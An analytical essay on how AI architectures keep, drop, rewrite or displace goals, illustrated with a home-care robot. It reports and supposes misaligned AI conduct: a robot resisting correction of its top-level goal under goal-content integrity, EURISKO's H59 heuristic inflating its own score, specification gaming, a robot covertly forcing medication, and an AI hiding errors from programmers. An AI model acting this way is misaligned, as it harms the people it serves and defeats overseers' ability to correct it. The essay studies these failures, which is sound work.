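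### An objective spread over many numbers

Drives let an agent respond sensibly to combinations of events that nobody listed in advance, but its objective then exists only in the combined effect of many settings. Bach, in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, points out that even survival is not one of MicroPsi's demands. An agent that survives does so because it keeps satisfying its needs for food, water and physical safety. Similarly, a drive-based robot would keep the resident well only if its drives happened to have that result.

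Bach gives each demand a weight, a gain for satisfying it, a loss for frustrating it and a rate of decay. He proposes that these numbers determine an agent's personality. For example, an agent whose competence and certainty decay quickly, and which loses a lot of both when it fails, will be anxious. An agent that loses a lot of both when it fails but gains little when it succeeds will be conscientious, because it has more to lose than to gain by taking risks. The robot's developers would want conscientiousness, but they could not write it down as a goal and would have to find numbers that produce it.

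The slides on CLARION name 16 built-in drives. With 20 possible goals, an agent could need 320 relevance figures, plus a gain and a baseline for each drive. These numbers also interact. Suppose the developers find that their robot may abandon the resident in a fire, and raise the baseline of nurturance from 0.20 to 0.40. Taking the resident outside now always scores at least 0.82, against 0.79 for leaving without the resident, which solves the problem.

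However, the robot also has the goal of keeping the resident company, with a relevance of 0.7 to nurturance. Before the change, this goal scored 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 on a quiet afternoon when the resident needed nothing. Charging scored 0.24 when the robot had 5 per cent of its battery left and the charging station was out of sight, so the robot went to recharge. After the change, keeping the resident company scores 0.28, more than charging, so the robot stays until its battery runs out and cannot give the medicine that evening.

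No single setting in this example is obviously wrong, so the developers would probably find the fault only by simulating many situations. Some designers nevertheless consider diffuse motivation safer than a single dominant goal. ICARUS is easier to inspect, because a developer can see that it nominates the goal "the resident is outside" when there is smoke, and with what priority. But its list does not include the reason the resident should be outside. If the kitchen fills with gas and no entry mentions gas, ICARUS will not nominate the goal of leaving, and the robot will carry on with the medicine. In CLARION, a gas sensor that feeds the danger drive would be enough to make the robot consider every goal that has helped it escape danger before, including leaving without the resident.

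## When an agent keeps, drops or rewrites a goal

CLARION's bonus for the current goal and MicroPsi's selection threshold keep a robot from being diverted by every distraction, but neither specifies the grounds for abandoning a goal. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have explicit rules for this. They have beliefs about the world, desires that may conflict with one another, and intentions, which are the courses of action they have committed to. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues report that BDI has become possibly the best known model, among researchers on agent theories and languages, of agents that reason about what to do.

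The model draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated an intention as a partial plan that the agent is committed to carrying out. An intention is useful because the agent does not reconsider it at every moment. If the home-care robot decides at noon to give the medicine at eight, it can plan to recharge at six, and the resident's daughter can stay at work knowing that the robot will give the dose. If the robot decided afresh every minute, neither of them could rely on the eight o'clock dose when making other plans, and the robot would use up its computing time on deciding. However, a committed agent sometimes continues with a plan it would have dropped if it had reconsidered.

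### Persistent goals

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, put this idea into logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised definition, by which an agent x has a persistent goal p, for a reason q, if three things hold:

1. x believes that p is not true now.
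2. x wants p to be true at some point.
3. x continues to want this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

In symbols:

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p))

BEL stands for belief, and UNTIL(a, b) means that b stays true until a becomes true. If the designer leaves out q, the agent is "fanatically" committed and drops the goal only on success or impossibility. The definition covers achievement goals such as "the medicine cabinet is open", but not "keep the resident well", because the resident may be well already.

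The reason q can be any statement. To make p a subgoal, the designer uses the agent's having the parent goal as the reason:

PGOAL(robot, the cabinet is open, GOAL(robot, ◇ the resident takes the medicine))

If the doctor cancels the prescription and the robot gives up the medicine goal, it loses its reason for opening the cabinet and may drop that goal too. In a longer chain of goals, the robot may drop a subgoal once it has achieved any goal above it.

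However, this clause permits the robot to drop the subgoal but does not require it to, so a robot that still wanted the cabinet open, as a NARS system might, would not violate the definition. An agent does have to drop a goal that it believes it can never achieve, because Cohen and Levesque require an agent's goals to be consistent with its beliefs.

Linking the subgoal to its parent is also not enough when the visitor brings the medicine. The robot still has the medicine goal, so q remains true and the robot stays committed to opening the cabinet. A designer could solve this by giving a fuller reason, such as "the robot has the medicine goal and the medicine is in the cabinet". Soar's goal dependency set collects facts of this kind automatically, but here the designer has to think of them in advance.

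When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot can take the resident outside without giving up the medicine goal, because the definition requires only that it want the dose taken at some point. But the definition doesn't specify which goal comes first. Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it would be better to give the agent changing priorities and let it drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

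Dropping a shared goal without telling the other agent can also cause trouble. Suppose the robot and the daughter have agreed that one of them will give the evening dose. The daughter gives it at half past seven and leaves. An ordinary persistent goal does not oblige her to tell the robot that she has achieved it, so the robot gives a second dose at eight. Levesque and colleagues define a joint commitment that prevents this. A partner who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible must replace it with the goal of making that fact known to both. Their account assumes that the partners can always reach this shared knowledge, so it does not cover a daughter who cannot contact the robot.

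### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intentions as separate from beliefs and goals, which lets a designer choose how firmly an agent holds them. They picture the future as a tree whose branches are the courses that events could take. Something is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch and "optional" if it holds on at least one. Each of their commitment strategies has the form:

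INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U R)

An agent that intends to bring about φ keeps that intention until the release condition R holds. Only R differs between the strategies.

| Strategy | Release condition R | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
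| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Suppose the robot intends the resident to take the evening medicine, and the last tablet falls down the drain. A single-minded robot drops the intention. An open-minded robot does too, because in this logic an agent cannot have a goal that it believes is unachievable. A blindly committed robot keeps the intention. Since an agent must also believe that its intentions are achievable, this robot has to keep believing that it can give the dose.

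If the doctor cancels the prescription while the tablet is still in the cabinet, only the open-minded robot can stop. The single-minded robot still intends to give the dose because doing so remains possible. Rao and Georgeff also require whatever an agent intends to be among its goals, so the single-minded robot has to keep the goal as well. A developer who chooses this strategy for reliability might end up with a robot that nobody can stop by removing the reason for its task.

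Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that an agent eventually drops every intention. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. That belief can be false, as when a robot wrongly concludes that the resident has swallowed the tablet. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, which they acknowledge is difficult for a real agent.

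The same axiom is awkward for a top-level goal like the robot's, because it implies that the robot will one day stop intending to keep the resident well. Rao and Georgeff point out this consequence for maintenance goals and suggest applying the axiom only to intended actions.

A designer can also use different strategies for ends and means, and Rao and Georgeff's logic allows an agent to be firmer about either one. They single out an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so it may change its goal but does not reconsider a method once it has committed to it. A home-care robot should probably do the opposite, staying committed to the resident's health and quickly abandoning any method that no longer serves it.

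### Subgoals on a stack of plans

These logics describe how an agent should behave, and a programmer still has to build one. AgentSpeak is a programming language that Rao designed for BDI agents. Its programs consist largely of plans, each with a trigger, a context in which it applies, and a body of actions and subgoals. An AgentSpeak-style interpreter would handle the robot's evening task like this:

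1. At eight o'clock, the robot acquires the goal "the resident takes the evening medicine". Two plans have this goal as their trigger. One fetches the medicine from the cabinet, and applies if the medicine is there. The other asks a neighbour to bring some, and applies if the neighbour is at home.
2. The interpreter chooses the first plan and starts a new intention, a stack with this plan at the bottom.
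3. The first step of the plan is the subgoal "the medicine cabinet is open". The interpreter finds a plan for that, "pull the handle", and places it on top of the stack. The medicine plan waits.
4. If the door opens, the interpreter removes the finished plan from the stack and continues with the medicine plan.

If the door is jammed, the outcome depends on the language. AgentSpeak allows an agent to drop the whole intention, so the robot could give up on the medicine. This is weaker than single-minded commitment, since the dose could still be given. In other BDI languages, such as CAN, the agent first tries the remaining plans for the same subgoal. If the robot has no other way to open the cabinet, the failure passes down the stack to the medicine plan, and the robot asks the neighbour instead. It gives up the medicine goal only when no plan for that goal is left.

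The interpreter checks a plan's context when it chooses the plan, but normally doesn't check again while the plan is running. The visitor's arrival therefore doesn't affect a robot already on its way to the cabinet, unless the programmer has written a plan that responds to it. The smoke alarm is easier to handle because it starts a second intention with its own stack. The programmer's selection rule can run that intention first while the medicine stack waits unchanged.

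### How often to reconsider

A programmer could make the robot review its intentions before each action, but reviewing takes time. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared two extreme policies in several types of environment. A bold agent reconsiders only after carrying out its current plan, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette had presented a year earlier in *Introducing the Tileworld*. Tileworld simulates a robot in a changing, unpredictable environment, and the experimenter can adjust both. The experiments showed that an agent can benefit from filtering, or screening out new options that do not fit its existing intentions.

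Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, compared bold and cautious agents with an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. In their version, an agent moves around a grid 20 squares wide and scores 10 points for each hole it reaches. A new hole appears every 60 to 240 time steps and lasts for 240 to 960. Each trial ran for 15,000 time steps, with 25 trials. Schut and Wooldridge varied two things:

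- *Dynamism*, the speed of the world relative to the agent, ranged from 1 to 80.
- *Planning cost*, the number of time steps needed to make a plan, was 0, 1, 2 or 4.

They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slowly changing worlds, but worse once dynamism passed about 28. If holes age at the speed of the world, a hole at that level of dynamism lasts only 9 to 34 of the agent's moves. Crossing the grid can take 19 moves, so a bold agent may often be heading for a hole that has already closed. The adaptive agent beat both at every level of dynamism.

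When making a plan took four time steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most because it replanned after every move. The adaptive agent was then about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

The adaptive agent follows a simple rule. It reconsiders if:

distance to its chosen hole > average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes

The estimate counts the holes that have probably appeared since the agent last reconsidered. With an average distance of 8 and two new holes, the agent reconsiders only if its hole is more than 4 squares away. It is therefore more committed when it is near its goal, and less committed when a lot may have changed. It also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen during planning, so the plan goes out of date sooner.

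Schut and Wooldridge gave the adaptive agent the rate at which holes appear and kept that rate constant. A household robot would have to learn such rates, which would be little help in predicting a rare event like a fire. Tileworld is also simpler than the medicine task because every hole is worth the same and none is a step towards another goal. The results show that the best frequency of reconsideration depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes, but they leave open whether an agent that reconsiders will recognise that a subgoal no longer helps achieve its parent goal.

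### Changing the goal instead of the plan

The agents described so far either keep a goal or drop it. Research on *goal reasoning* covers agents that can also create their own goals and change existing ones. In one branch, an agent compares what happens with what it expected, explains any difference, and sets a goal in response. If a truck fails to move because it is stuck in mud, the agent adopts the goal of freeing the truck.

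The Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA) represents a change of goal as an operation called a goal transformation. Its developers want an agent to alter a goal as little as possible when circumstances make the original unsuitable. In their example, a force has the goal of securing a town centre, but the battle has moved to a neighbouring area. Even a perfect plan for the old location would be useless, so the agent should change the location in the goal.

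MIDCA has two cycles of reasoning. In the first, the agent perceives the world, interprets it, checks its goals, selects some to pursue, makes a plan and acts. The second cycle monitors a record of the first and can intervene in it. MIDCA's developers demonstrated a goal transformation with an agent that builds towers of toy blocks, using mortar to make them sturdy:

1. The agent has the goal of a sturdy tower with three mortared joints, but only one piece of mortar is available.
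2. The first cycle selects this goal and fails to find a plan for it.
3. The second cycle detects the failure, because the developers have given it the expectation that planning will produce a plan.
4. It adopts a goal about the agent's own reasoning, which is that the first cycle should have an achievable goal.
5. To achieve this, it replaces the relation "stably on" with the more general relation "on". The goal is now an ordinary tower.
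6. The first cycle selects the new goal, finds a plan and builds the tower.

The developers note that a programmer could also put this change inside the planner, as a rule that checks for mortar and uses a different method when there is too little. That avoids the failed planning attempt, but the programmer has to write knowledge about changing goals into the planner's methods. With the second cycle, the same mechanism works with any planner, and the agent can reason about the change.

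To test the idea, the developers ran MIDCA 260 times, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. The agent scored one point for each block in a tower and another for each mortared joint, so a tower of four blocks was worth 7 points with mortar and 4 without. When there was enough mortar, the agent performed equally well whether or not it could change its goals. When mortar was scarce, the agent with fixed goals fell to zero, while the agent that could change its goals still earned points for towers without mortar.

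This result depended heavily on the scoring. An ordinary tower earned 57 per cent as many points as a sturdy one, so building one was bound to score better than building nothing. If the tower had to support a heavy load, an ordinary one might be worthless or even dangerous, and the same transformation would waste the blocks. MIDCA changed the goal because no plan existed for the original one, without first estimating what the weaker goal would be worth.

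The developers recognise a more general danger that an agent allowed to retract goals could retract all of them, and a plan to do nothing would then succeed perfectly. They recommend using goal operations cautiously, but leave open how an agent should decide whether to change its plan or its goal.

### Who may rewrite what

If the medicine cabinet is jammed, the robot might replace the subgoal "the medicine cabinet is open" with "the neighbour has brought the medicine". It can check the new subgoal against the parent goal by predicting whether the resident will now take the medicine. If the resident refuses all treatment, the robot might replace its top-level goal, "keep the resident well", with "keep the resident comfortable". The new goal resembles the old one and is easier to achieve, but the robot has no higher goal to check it against, so only the people who set the original goal can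 judge whether the new one is acceptable.

MIDCA does not mark this difference. In the tower experiment, the agent weakened the goal its developers had given it, and no higher goal limited the change. A transformation has a name, parameters, preconditions and a result. The preconditions for generalising a goal cover the relation in the goal and whether a more general relation exists, but not who set the goal or what it is for. If a robot had the goal "the resident takes a prescribed tablet" and no prescribed tablets were left, it could generalise the goal to "the resident takes a tablet", which any tablet in the cabinet would satisfy. A developer could add a precondition that the new goal must still achieve its parent goal, but the agent would need a record of the parent goal to check this.

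The system in *Beyond the Rational Player* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2013) plays Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Its top-level goals come from the game's conditions for winning, while its subgoals come from what it learns about the game. The system watches an instructor play, learns which quantities affect others, and uses these influences to build a network of subgoals from the top down. If it learns that food grown on the land around a city adds to the city's supply, it adds maximising food on that land as a subgoal of maximising the city's food.

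As the system learns, it revises the network below the top-level goals. A mistaken lesson could lead it to grow food in the wrong place, but would not change what counts as winning. Hinrichs and Forbus store the network because computing it for every decision was unacceptably slow, and retrieving a stored link between goals was 36 to 250 times faster. They chose the structure for efficiency and flexibility, and the top-level goals stay separate from what the system learns because a game has fixed rules for winning. A home-care robot has no such rules, so its developers would have to decide which goals to protect.

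A BDI agent holds its ends more firmly than its means only if its designer specifies this. Rao and Georgeff's logic can express the distinction but doesn't require it. An AgentSpeak-style interpreter can replace a failed plan or drop a goal, but it weakens a goal only if the programmer writes a plan that does so.

The reason q for a persistent goal need not be one of the agent's own goals. Cohen and Levesque also make one agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about what another agent intends. The robot's developers could use "the resident's family still wants this" as the reason for a goal that the robot doesn't derive from any other. The family could then release the robot from the goal by telling it that they had changed their minds, while difficulty alone would not release it. Because release depends on what the robot believes about the family, a misunderstood remark could also release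 it.

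## How subgoals come to displace the goals they served

MIDCA rewrites a goal because its developers gave it an operation for doing so. An agent without such an operation can still stop serving its top-level goal through goal displacement, in which a subgoal comes to direct the agent's behaviour independently of the goal it served, or even against it. The home-care robot can fail in this way while "keep the resident well" stays unchanged in its memory. This failure can happen in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

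### The subgoal outlives its reason

Suppose a neighbour has agreed to bring the evening medicine, and the robot adopts the subgoal "the front door is unlocked" so she can come in. If the robot keeps this subgoal after she has delivered the medicine and left, it will unlock the door again whenever someone locks it, and a confused resident may wander into the street at night.

In NARS, a subgoal can displace the goal it served because a derived goal has its own desire-value and no lasting link to its parent. A system that keeps the link can fail in the same way if it is slow to update its subgoals. Yudkowsky considers an AI whose only top-level goal can be achieved once and never undone. After it succeeds, every action has a value of zero, so the AI has no basis for choosing between actions. It might stop or act at random. But if it has not updated some of its subgoals, it might keep pursuing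 them, since no other goal competes with them.

### Side effects defeat the parent goal

Yudkowsky's main example of "subgoal stomp" is an AI that someone asks to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into hardware to get more computing power. This kills everyone, probably including the person who wanted the proof. Yudkowsky compares this mistake to putting on your shoes before your socks, on a larger scale.

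He identifies two obvious ways this could happen. The AI may have the right top-level goal but fail to predict how pursuing its subgoal will affect that goal, because it lacks the knowledge or devotes too little computation to the question. Or someone may have made solving the Riemann Hypothesis the top-level goal.

The robot could make the first mistake with a jammed cabinet by pulling so hard that the cabinet comes off the wall and the only bottle of medicine breaks. The door would then be open, so the robot would have achieved its subgoal as worded.

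Yudkowsky's remedy is a quick test for deciding how carefully to examine each action. For the Riemann AI, he thinks it would be enough to estimate how many grams of matter the action affects and check the consequences thoroughly if the number is large. The robot could apply a similar test to the force of a pull.

A test of this kind can miss harm that builds up from small actions, a failure Yudkowsky calls autonomic blindness. In his example, an AI damages its entire memory without deciding to, because a million small decisions each alter one 64-kilobyte block. The robot might look for the tablets by taking boxes out of the cabinet one at a time. Emptying the cabinet all at once would trigger a careful check, but moving one box does not, so the robot ends up putting every medicine on the table within the resident's reach. Yudkowsky expected developers to solve this problem before any AI could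 harm a person, but he did not think they should rely on that. As one safeguard, he suggests a process that looks for large, unexpected patterns among small decisions.

### A habit runs without checking the goal

Soar can use chunking to turn a piece of reasoning into a rule that fires without repeating the reasoning. Yudkowsky calls a similar danger *habituation*, in which shortcuts that promote a subgoal accumulate until they operate where the subgoal makes no sense. As his example he chose a mistake no human would make, because he thought people were too quick to imagine an AI with human weaknesses. For eight weeks, a programmer asks an AI the time, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day he asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen PM" because it has formed the habit of starting its answer with "six".

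The robot might form a more dangerous habit. If the doctor has prescribed two tablets every evening for months, the robot may learn to take two from the box without looking at the prescription. It then still hands over two after the doctor reduces the dose to one.

Yudkowsky replies that habituation is undesirable under the AI's own goals whenever it makes the AI ignore something relevant. An AI that foresees this problem will therefore try to prevent it. For instance, it could record which subgoal each shortcut came from, so that it can cancel both together. It could also predict which tasks will depend on changing circumstances and avoid forming habits for them.

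This gives the AI a reason to prevent bad habits, but not necessarily the ability. The shortcut in the clock example gave the right hour every time for eight weeks, so the AI could not have found the fault by reviewing its past answers. It would have had to work out when "six" would stop being correct. A record of a habit's origins also has to contain the right information. The robot's medicine goal still stands after the doctor changes the dose, so the record would need to link the habit to the prescription, because a link to the goal would not help.

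Yudkowsky makes an exception for habits that affect decisions about changing the goal system. Such a habit could alter the top-level goal, and the AI might then have no reason to correct the change. He considers this a route to catastrophe and says that an AI should always make these decisions consciously, after examining their consequences very broadly.

### Credit goes to a marker of success

A learning system needs some internal measure of success, such as a score or a reward, but this measure can rise without the system becoming more successful.

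Subgoals came to displace the goals they served in EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields ranging from number theory to chip design. EURISKO scored the worth of its concepts and heuristics from 0 to 1,000. Other things being equal, it gave priority to heuristics with higher scores.

In *EURISKO* (1983), his account of the program, Lenat reports that one of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. He and his colleagues were excited but could not see what H59 was doing so well. When they monitored it, they found that whenever EURISKO produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguards, so Lenat's group finally made a small part of the code inaccessible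 to the rules.

Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It was itself machine-made and happened to be one of the first that EURISKO eliminated, which ended the problem.

Lenat does not report how long H59 kept its score or how much it distorted EURISKO's other work. He also does not describe making discoveries as an explicit top-level goal that H59 could have displaced. The case shows that a score can stop measuring what it was meant to measure even when nothing in the program plans to inflate it. In a program that creates new rules and favours those with high scores, one rule that raises its own score is enough to cause this.

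The robot could develop a similar fault if it received its reward whenever the medicine log showed "taken". In ACT-R, "pull the handle" settled at a utility of only 40 because its reward of 100 came a minute later. A rule that writes a false entry one second before the reward would settle at 99.

Some critics of Yudkowsky's approach argued that every system's real goal must be its own indicator of success. One of his two main replies is that a mind that confused its goals with a counter of achieved goals should also confuse the counter with its belief about the counter, and so on without end. This reply is not convincing, because a system might pursue whichever indicator its decision procedure reads.

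His better reply is that an AI judges possible futures by its present goals. It would predict that inflating the counter would leave those goals neglected, so it would regard the short circuit as a defect. A robot that chose its actions by predicting their effect on the resident's health would have no reason to make a false log entry. But this reply applies only to systems that choose in that way. EURISKO instead favoured rules with high scores, and ACT-R chooses rules by utilities learned from past rewards.

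Yudkowsky also rejects the idea of a "rogue subgoal", arguing that subgoals have no "independent decisive power". If an AI is 90 per cent confident that a subgoal will help its parent goal, raising the stored figure to 100 per cent would make the AI spend more time on the subgoal and less on other goals. An AI that predicted this would find the change undesirable. This argument describes how a decision process should work, and H59 gained influence because EURISKO's process worked differently.

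### The designer puts a subgoal at the top

A Riemann Hypothesis disaster can also begin with the designer. People who ask for a proof want somebody to be alive to read it, and they would not kill six billion people to get it. A designer who makes "solve the Riemann Hypothesis" the AI's only top-level goal leaves out these preferences. Yudkowsky points out that the AI would then prefer to convert the whole solar system into computing hardware even if doing so helped only slightly, because its goals give no weight to what would be lost.

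The robot's developers might make this mistake out of caution, replacing "keep the resident well" with "the resident takes the evening medicine" because they worry about missed doses. One evening the resident has an allergic reaction to the tablet and refuses the next one. The robot hides it in some jam, which is correct by the robot's own goals.

*Subgoal Stomp* (2020), an entry in the LessWrong wiki, gives an example from business. A manager who wants better software pays staff a bonus for each bug they find and fix, so they create many bugs that are easy to find and fix. In the entry's other type of subgoal stomp, the agent's own goals change, as when a person seeks wealth in order to live better and ends up caring only about money. In Yudkowsky's case of poor prediction, by contrast, the AI's top-level goal stays the same. A developer inspecting the goals in memory might find one that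 had changed, but would find nothing wrong with the goals of a robot that had only failed to predict that the bottle would break.

The rules of a contest can also fail to match their purpose. With Lenat's help, EURISKO designed fleets that won a national tournament of a space-war game in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This suited Lenat, who wanted to win, but it would have been useless to someone who had set winning as a subgoal of learning about naval design.

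Selection can have the same result without a designer choosing it. Yudkowsky imagines chess-playing AIs that want to reproduce and try to win only because winners get copied. The developers introduce random changes and keep copying the best players. A version that wants only to win plays just as well, because the two goals never require different moves in the tournament. It also has a simpler goal system, so he expects the desire to reproduce to disappear eventually.

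### Functional autonomy and goal alienation

Yudkowsky treats displacement as an error. Wang, the designer of NARS, calls one form of it goal alienation and considers it a normal part of intelligence. He takes the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that an adult motive grows out of an earlier one but then sustains itself, so that any remaining bond between the two is "historical, not functional". He opposed theories that trace every adult motive to a few basic instincts. One of his examples is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Another is a good workman who cannot do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money.

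Allport also cites experiments with rats. Some learned a habit only because they were hungry, but often still performed it when fully fed. Others kept taking a long path to a goal for a time after learning a shorter one.

The experiments are better evidence for persistent habits than for new goals. A rat may take the long path without wanting to take it. The sailor does seem to want the sea, but everyday examples can't rule out that the sea meets some other present need, such as excitement. The difference between a habit and a goal would matter in a robot. A locked door would stop a robot that opened the cabinet only out of habit, whereas a robot with the goal of opening the cabinet would look for the key.

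*The self-organization of goals* extends Allport's idea to all intelligent systems. Wang says a derived goal starts as a means to its parent goal and may become an end in itself. He argues that this can do harm even when the original goals are good, because a system derives its subgoals from beliefs that only summarise its experience. It may believe that goal B is a step towards goal A, then find that achieving B has made A impossible.

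Wang accepts that a designer could allow only subgoals that the system can prove to be consistent with its original goals, but says the result would be like a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask. He adds that goal alienation is the source of much that people admire, including the enjoyment of music and scientists' pursuit of research for its own sake, and concludes that banning it would mean banning intelligence.

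Wang is right that requiring a robot to prove its subgoals will help would severely limit it, since it can't prove even that opening the cabinet tonight will help the resident. But a system can adopt an uncertain subgoal and still drop it when the reason for it disappears, as Soar does. Wang's argument therefore shows that designers can't guarantee harmless subgoals, but it doesn't show that they must let subgoals persist after the reasons for them are gone.

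Whether alienation is admirable depends on whose goals are used to judge it. *Subgoal Stomp* treats human evolution as another example: curiosity and the desire for status once served reproduction, and people now value them for themselves. People can be glad of this change because they judge it by their present values. The robot's developers would judge the robot by the goal they gave it, and would not be pleased if it came to value opening cabinets for its own sake.

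An alienated goal still comes from a parent goal and a belief, so Wang thinks developers must pay as much attention to what a system experiences as to its original goals. He does not infer that AI will get out of control.

### Whether a system can afford to check

Wang and Yudkowsky disagree partly about resources. Wang objects that tracking the origin of every goal takes too many, whereas Yudkowsky wants an AI to check the whole path to the top-level goal before acting. Soar's history partly supports both views, since its developers abandoned detailed records of reasons as too slow but kept a simpler list.

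EURISKO used a method that needed even less computation. Each task on its agenda had a rating based on a set of reasons, and EURISKO reevaluated the top task's reasons before starting it. If the rating fell below that of the next task, EURISKO returned the task to the agenda and checked the new top task. Lenat had found that reasons often became outdated but that new ones rarely appeared at this stage. Because ratings almost never rose, EURISKO could safely leave the other tasks unchecked.

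With Lenat's method, a robot with 200 subgoals would re-examine the five links above the leading subgoal, and five more for each subgoal that lost its place, instead of revising up to 1,000 links whenever a belief changed. After the neighbour's visit, "the front door is unlocked" would lose its rating before the robot acted on it again. If a subgoal had dozens of parents, the robot could keep the subgoal as soon as it found one parent that still justified it.

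Wang's objection is therefore strong against updating every link all the time, but much weaker against a check just before acting. That check takes little computation, but it has limits. A smoke alarm can make a task far down the list urgent, and the robot would need another way to bring that task to the top. Rechecking the known reasons for a subgoal also doesn't reveal a side effect that the robot never considered. And if the ratings themselves are wrong, as H59's was, checking a task against them gives false reassurance.

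### Whether greater intelligence helps

Yudkowsky expects such mistakes to become rarer as an AI becomes more intelligent. He argues that an AI capable of converting the solar system could recognise that doing so was not Friendly. He also expects programmers to encounter many harmless mistakes in the laboratory before a catastrophic one, which would give them warning. Wang considers goal alienation inevitable in any truly intelligent system.

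Better prediction should help with side effects and outdated subgoals. A more capable robot would be more likely to foresee that the bottle will break, or that a habit will continue after the prescription changes. But if the developers have made taking the medicine the top-level goal, greater intelligence would only make the robot better at hiding the tablet. It is less certain how greater intelligence would affect false markers of success. EURISKO found gaps in the tournament rules that their designers had missed, and a more capable program might find more gaps in its own scoring. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not want to exploit them, but this again assumes that the AI chooses actions by their predicted effect on its top-level goal.

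Neither side measures how often goals drift, though researchers have since begun to do so for language-model agents. Yudkowsky also describes a "Nightmare Scenario" in which early warnings fail. A young self-modifying AI makes an innocent error that ruins its goal system, at a stage when it can hide such errors from its programmers but can't yet find them in its own code.

Nothing about H59 was hidden, but at first it looked like a great success. Lenat's group investigated the rule because its score was so high. They might have missed a rule that listed itself as a discoverer less often.

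## Designs meant to keep the top-level goal stable

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not inflate its own measure of success, because it judges possible futures by its present goals. By the same reasoning, it should usually refuse to change those goals. Omohundro (2008) expects systems that can modify themselves to analyse such changes very carefully. If a system altered the description of its goals in the wrong way, it could act against its current goals for its entire future, which it would regard as a disaster.

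### Goal-content integrity

An agent is more likely to achieve its present top-level goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this reason "goal-content integrity" and calls top-level goals "final goals." The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns.

In notation that Bostrom does not use, with U for the agent's present scoring of outcomes and E for an expected value, the agent accepts a new goal only if:

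E(U | adopt the new goal) > E(U | keep the present goal)

A robot deciding whether to accept a new top-level goal uses its present goal to judge both options. Suppose the home-care robot's developers gave it the top-level goal "the resident takes the evening medicine" and now want to replace this with "keep the resident well". The robot expects the resident to take 360 doses next year if it keeps its present goal. It expects 340 if it accepts the new one, because it would then skip doses that made the resident ill. Keeping the present goal leads to more doses, so the robot resists the correction.

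An agent therefore has as much reason to protect a badly specified goal as a good one. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, but he notes that giving a superintelligent agent a goal people would want may be difficult in practice.

The argument also assumes that the agent has goals about the future, can predict how a change would affect its behaviour, and acts on that prediction. Many hand-built architectures don't work this way. ACT-R chooses rules by their past rewards, and NARS can lose an original goal when its memory fills up, without deciding to give it up.

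Bostrom describes four situations in which even an agent that fits the argument might change its final goals:

- It may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it.
- Other agents may have preferences about its goals, which it has reason to satisfy or frustrate.
- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion.
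- Part of its goal may take up more storage or processing than it is worth. For example, a robot might delete what it knows about the value of avoiding frostbite if the resident never goes out in winter.

### A stated goal as an approximation

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky lists preserving current goal content as a subgoal to avoid. He wants the AI to keep aiming at what its programmers meant, even if they described it badly. A perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer misunderstood what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if every programmer did.

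He illustrates the difference between a purpose and its description with an imaginary planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. An AI with the goal "direct cars to the right" would keep doing so even if driving on the left saved lives, whereas an AI with the goal of reducing accidents could test both sides.

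Yudkowsky's *external reference semantics* extends this to the top-level goal. The AI treats its stated goal as a hypothesis about its real goal, which is something outside the AI that the programmers were trying to describe. What the programmers say is evidence about that real goal, so the AI learns more about it when they correct the stated one.

Suppose the robot's stated goal is "the resident takes the evening medicine". The robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that its developers meant exactly this, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that they meant the resident's health. The resident then has an allergic reaction to the tablet. Giving the next dose is worth 10 on the first hypothesis and −100 on the second, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23. The robot withholds the dose and asks the developers what they meant. If it had treated the stated goal as correct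 by definition, it would have valued the dose at 10 and given it.

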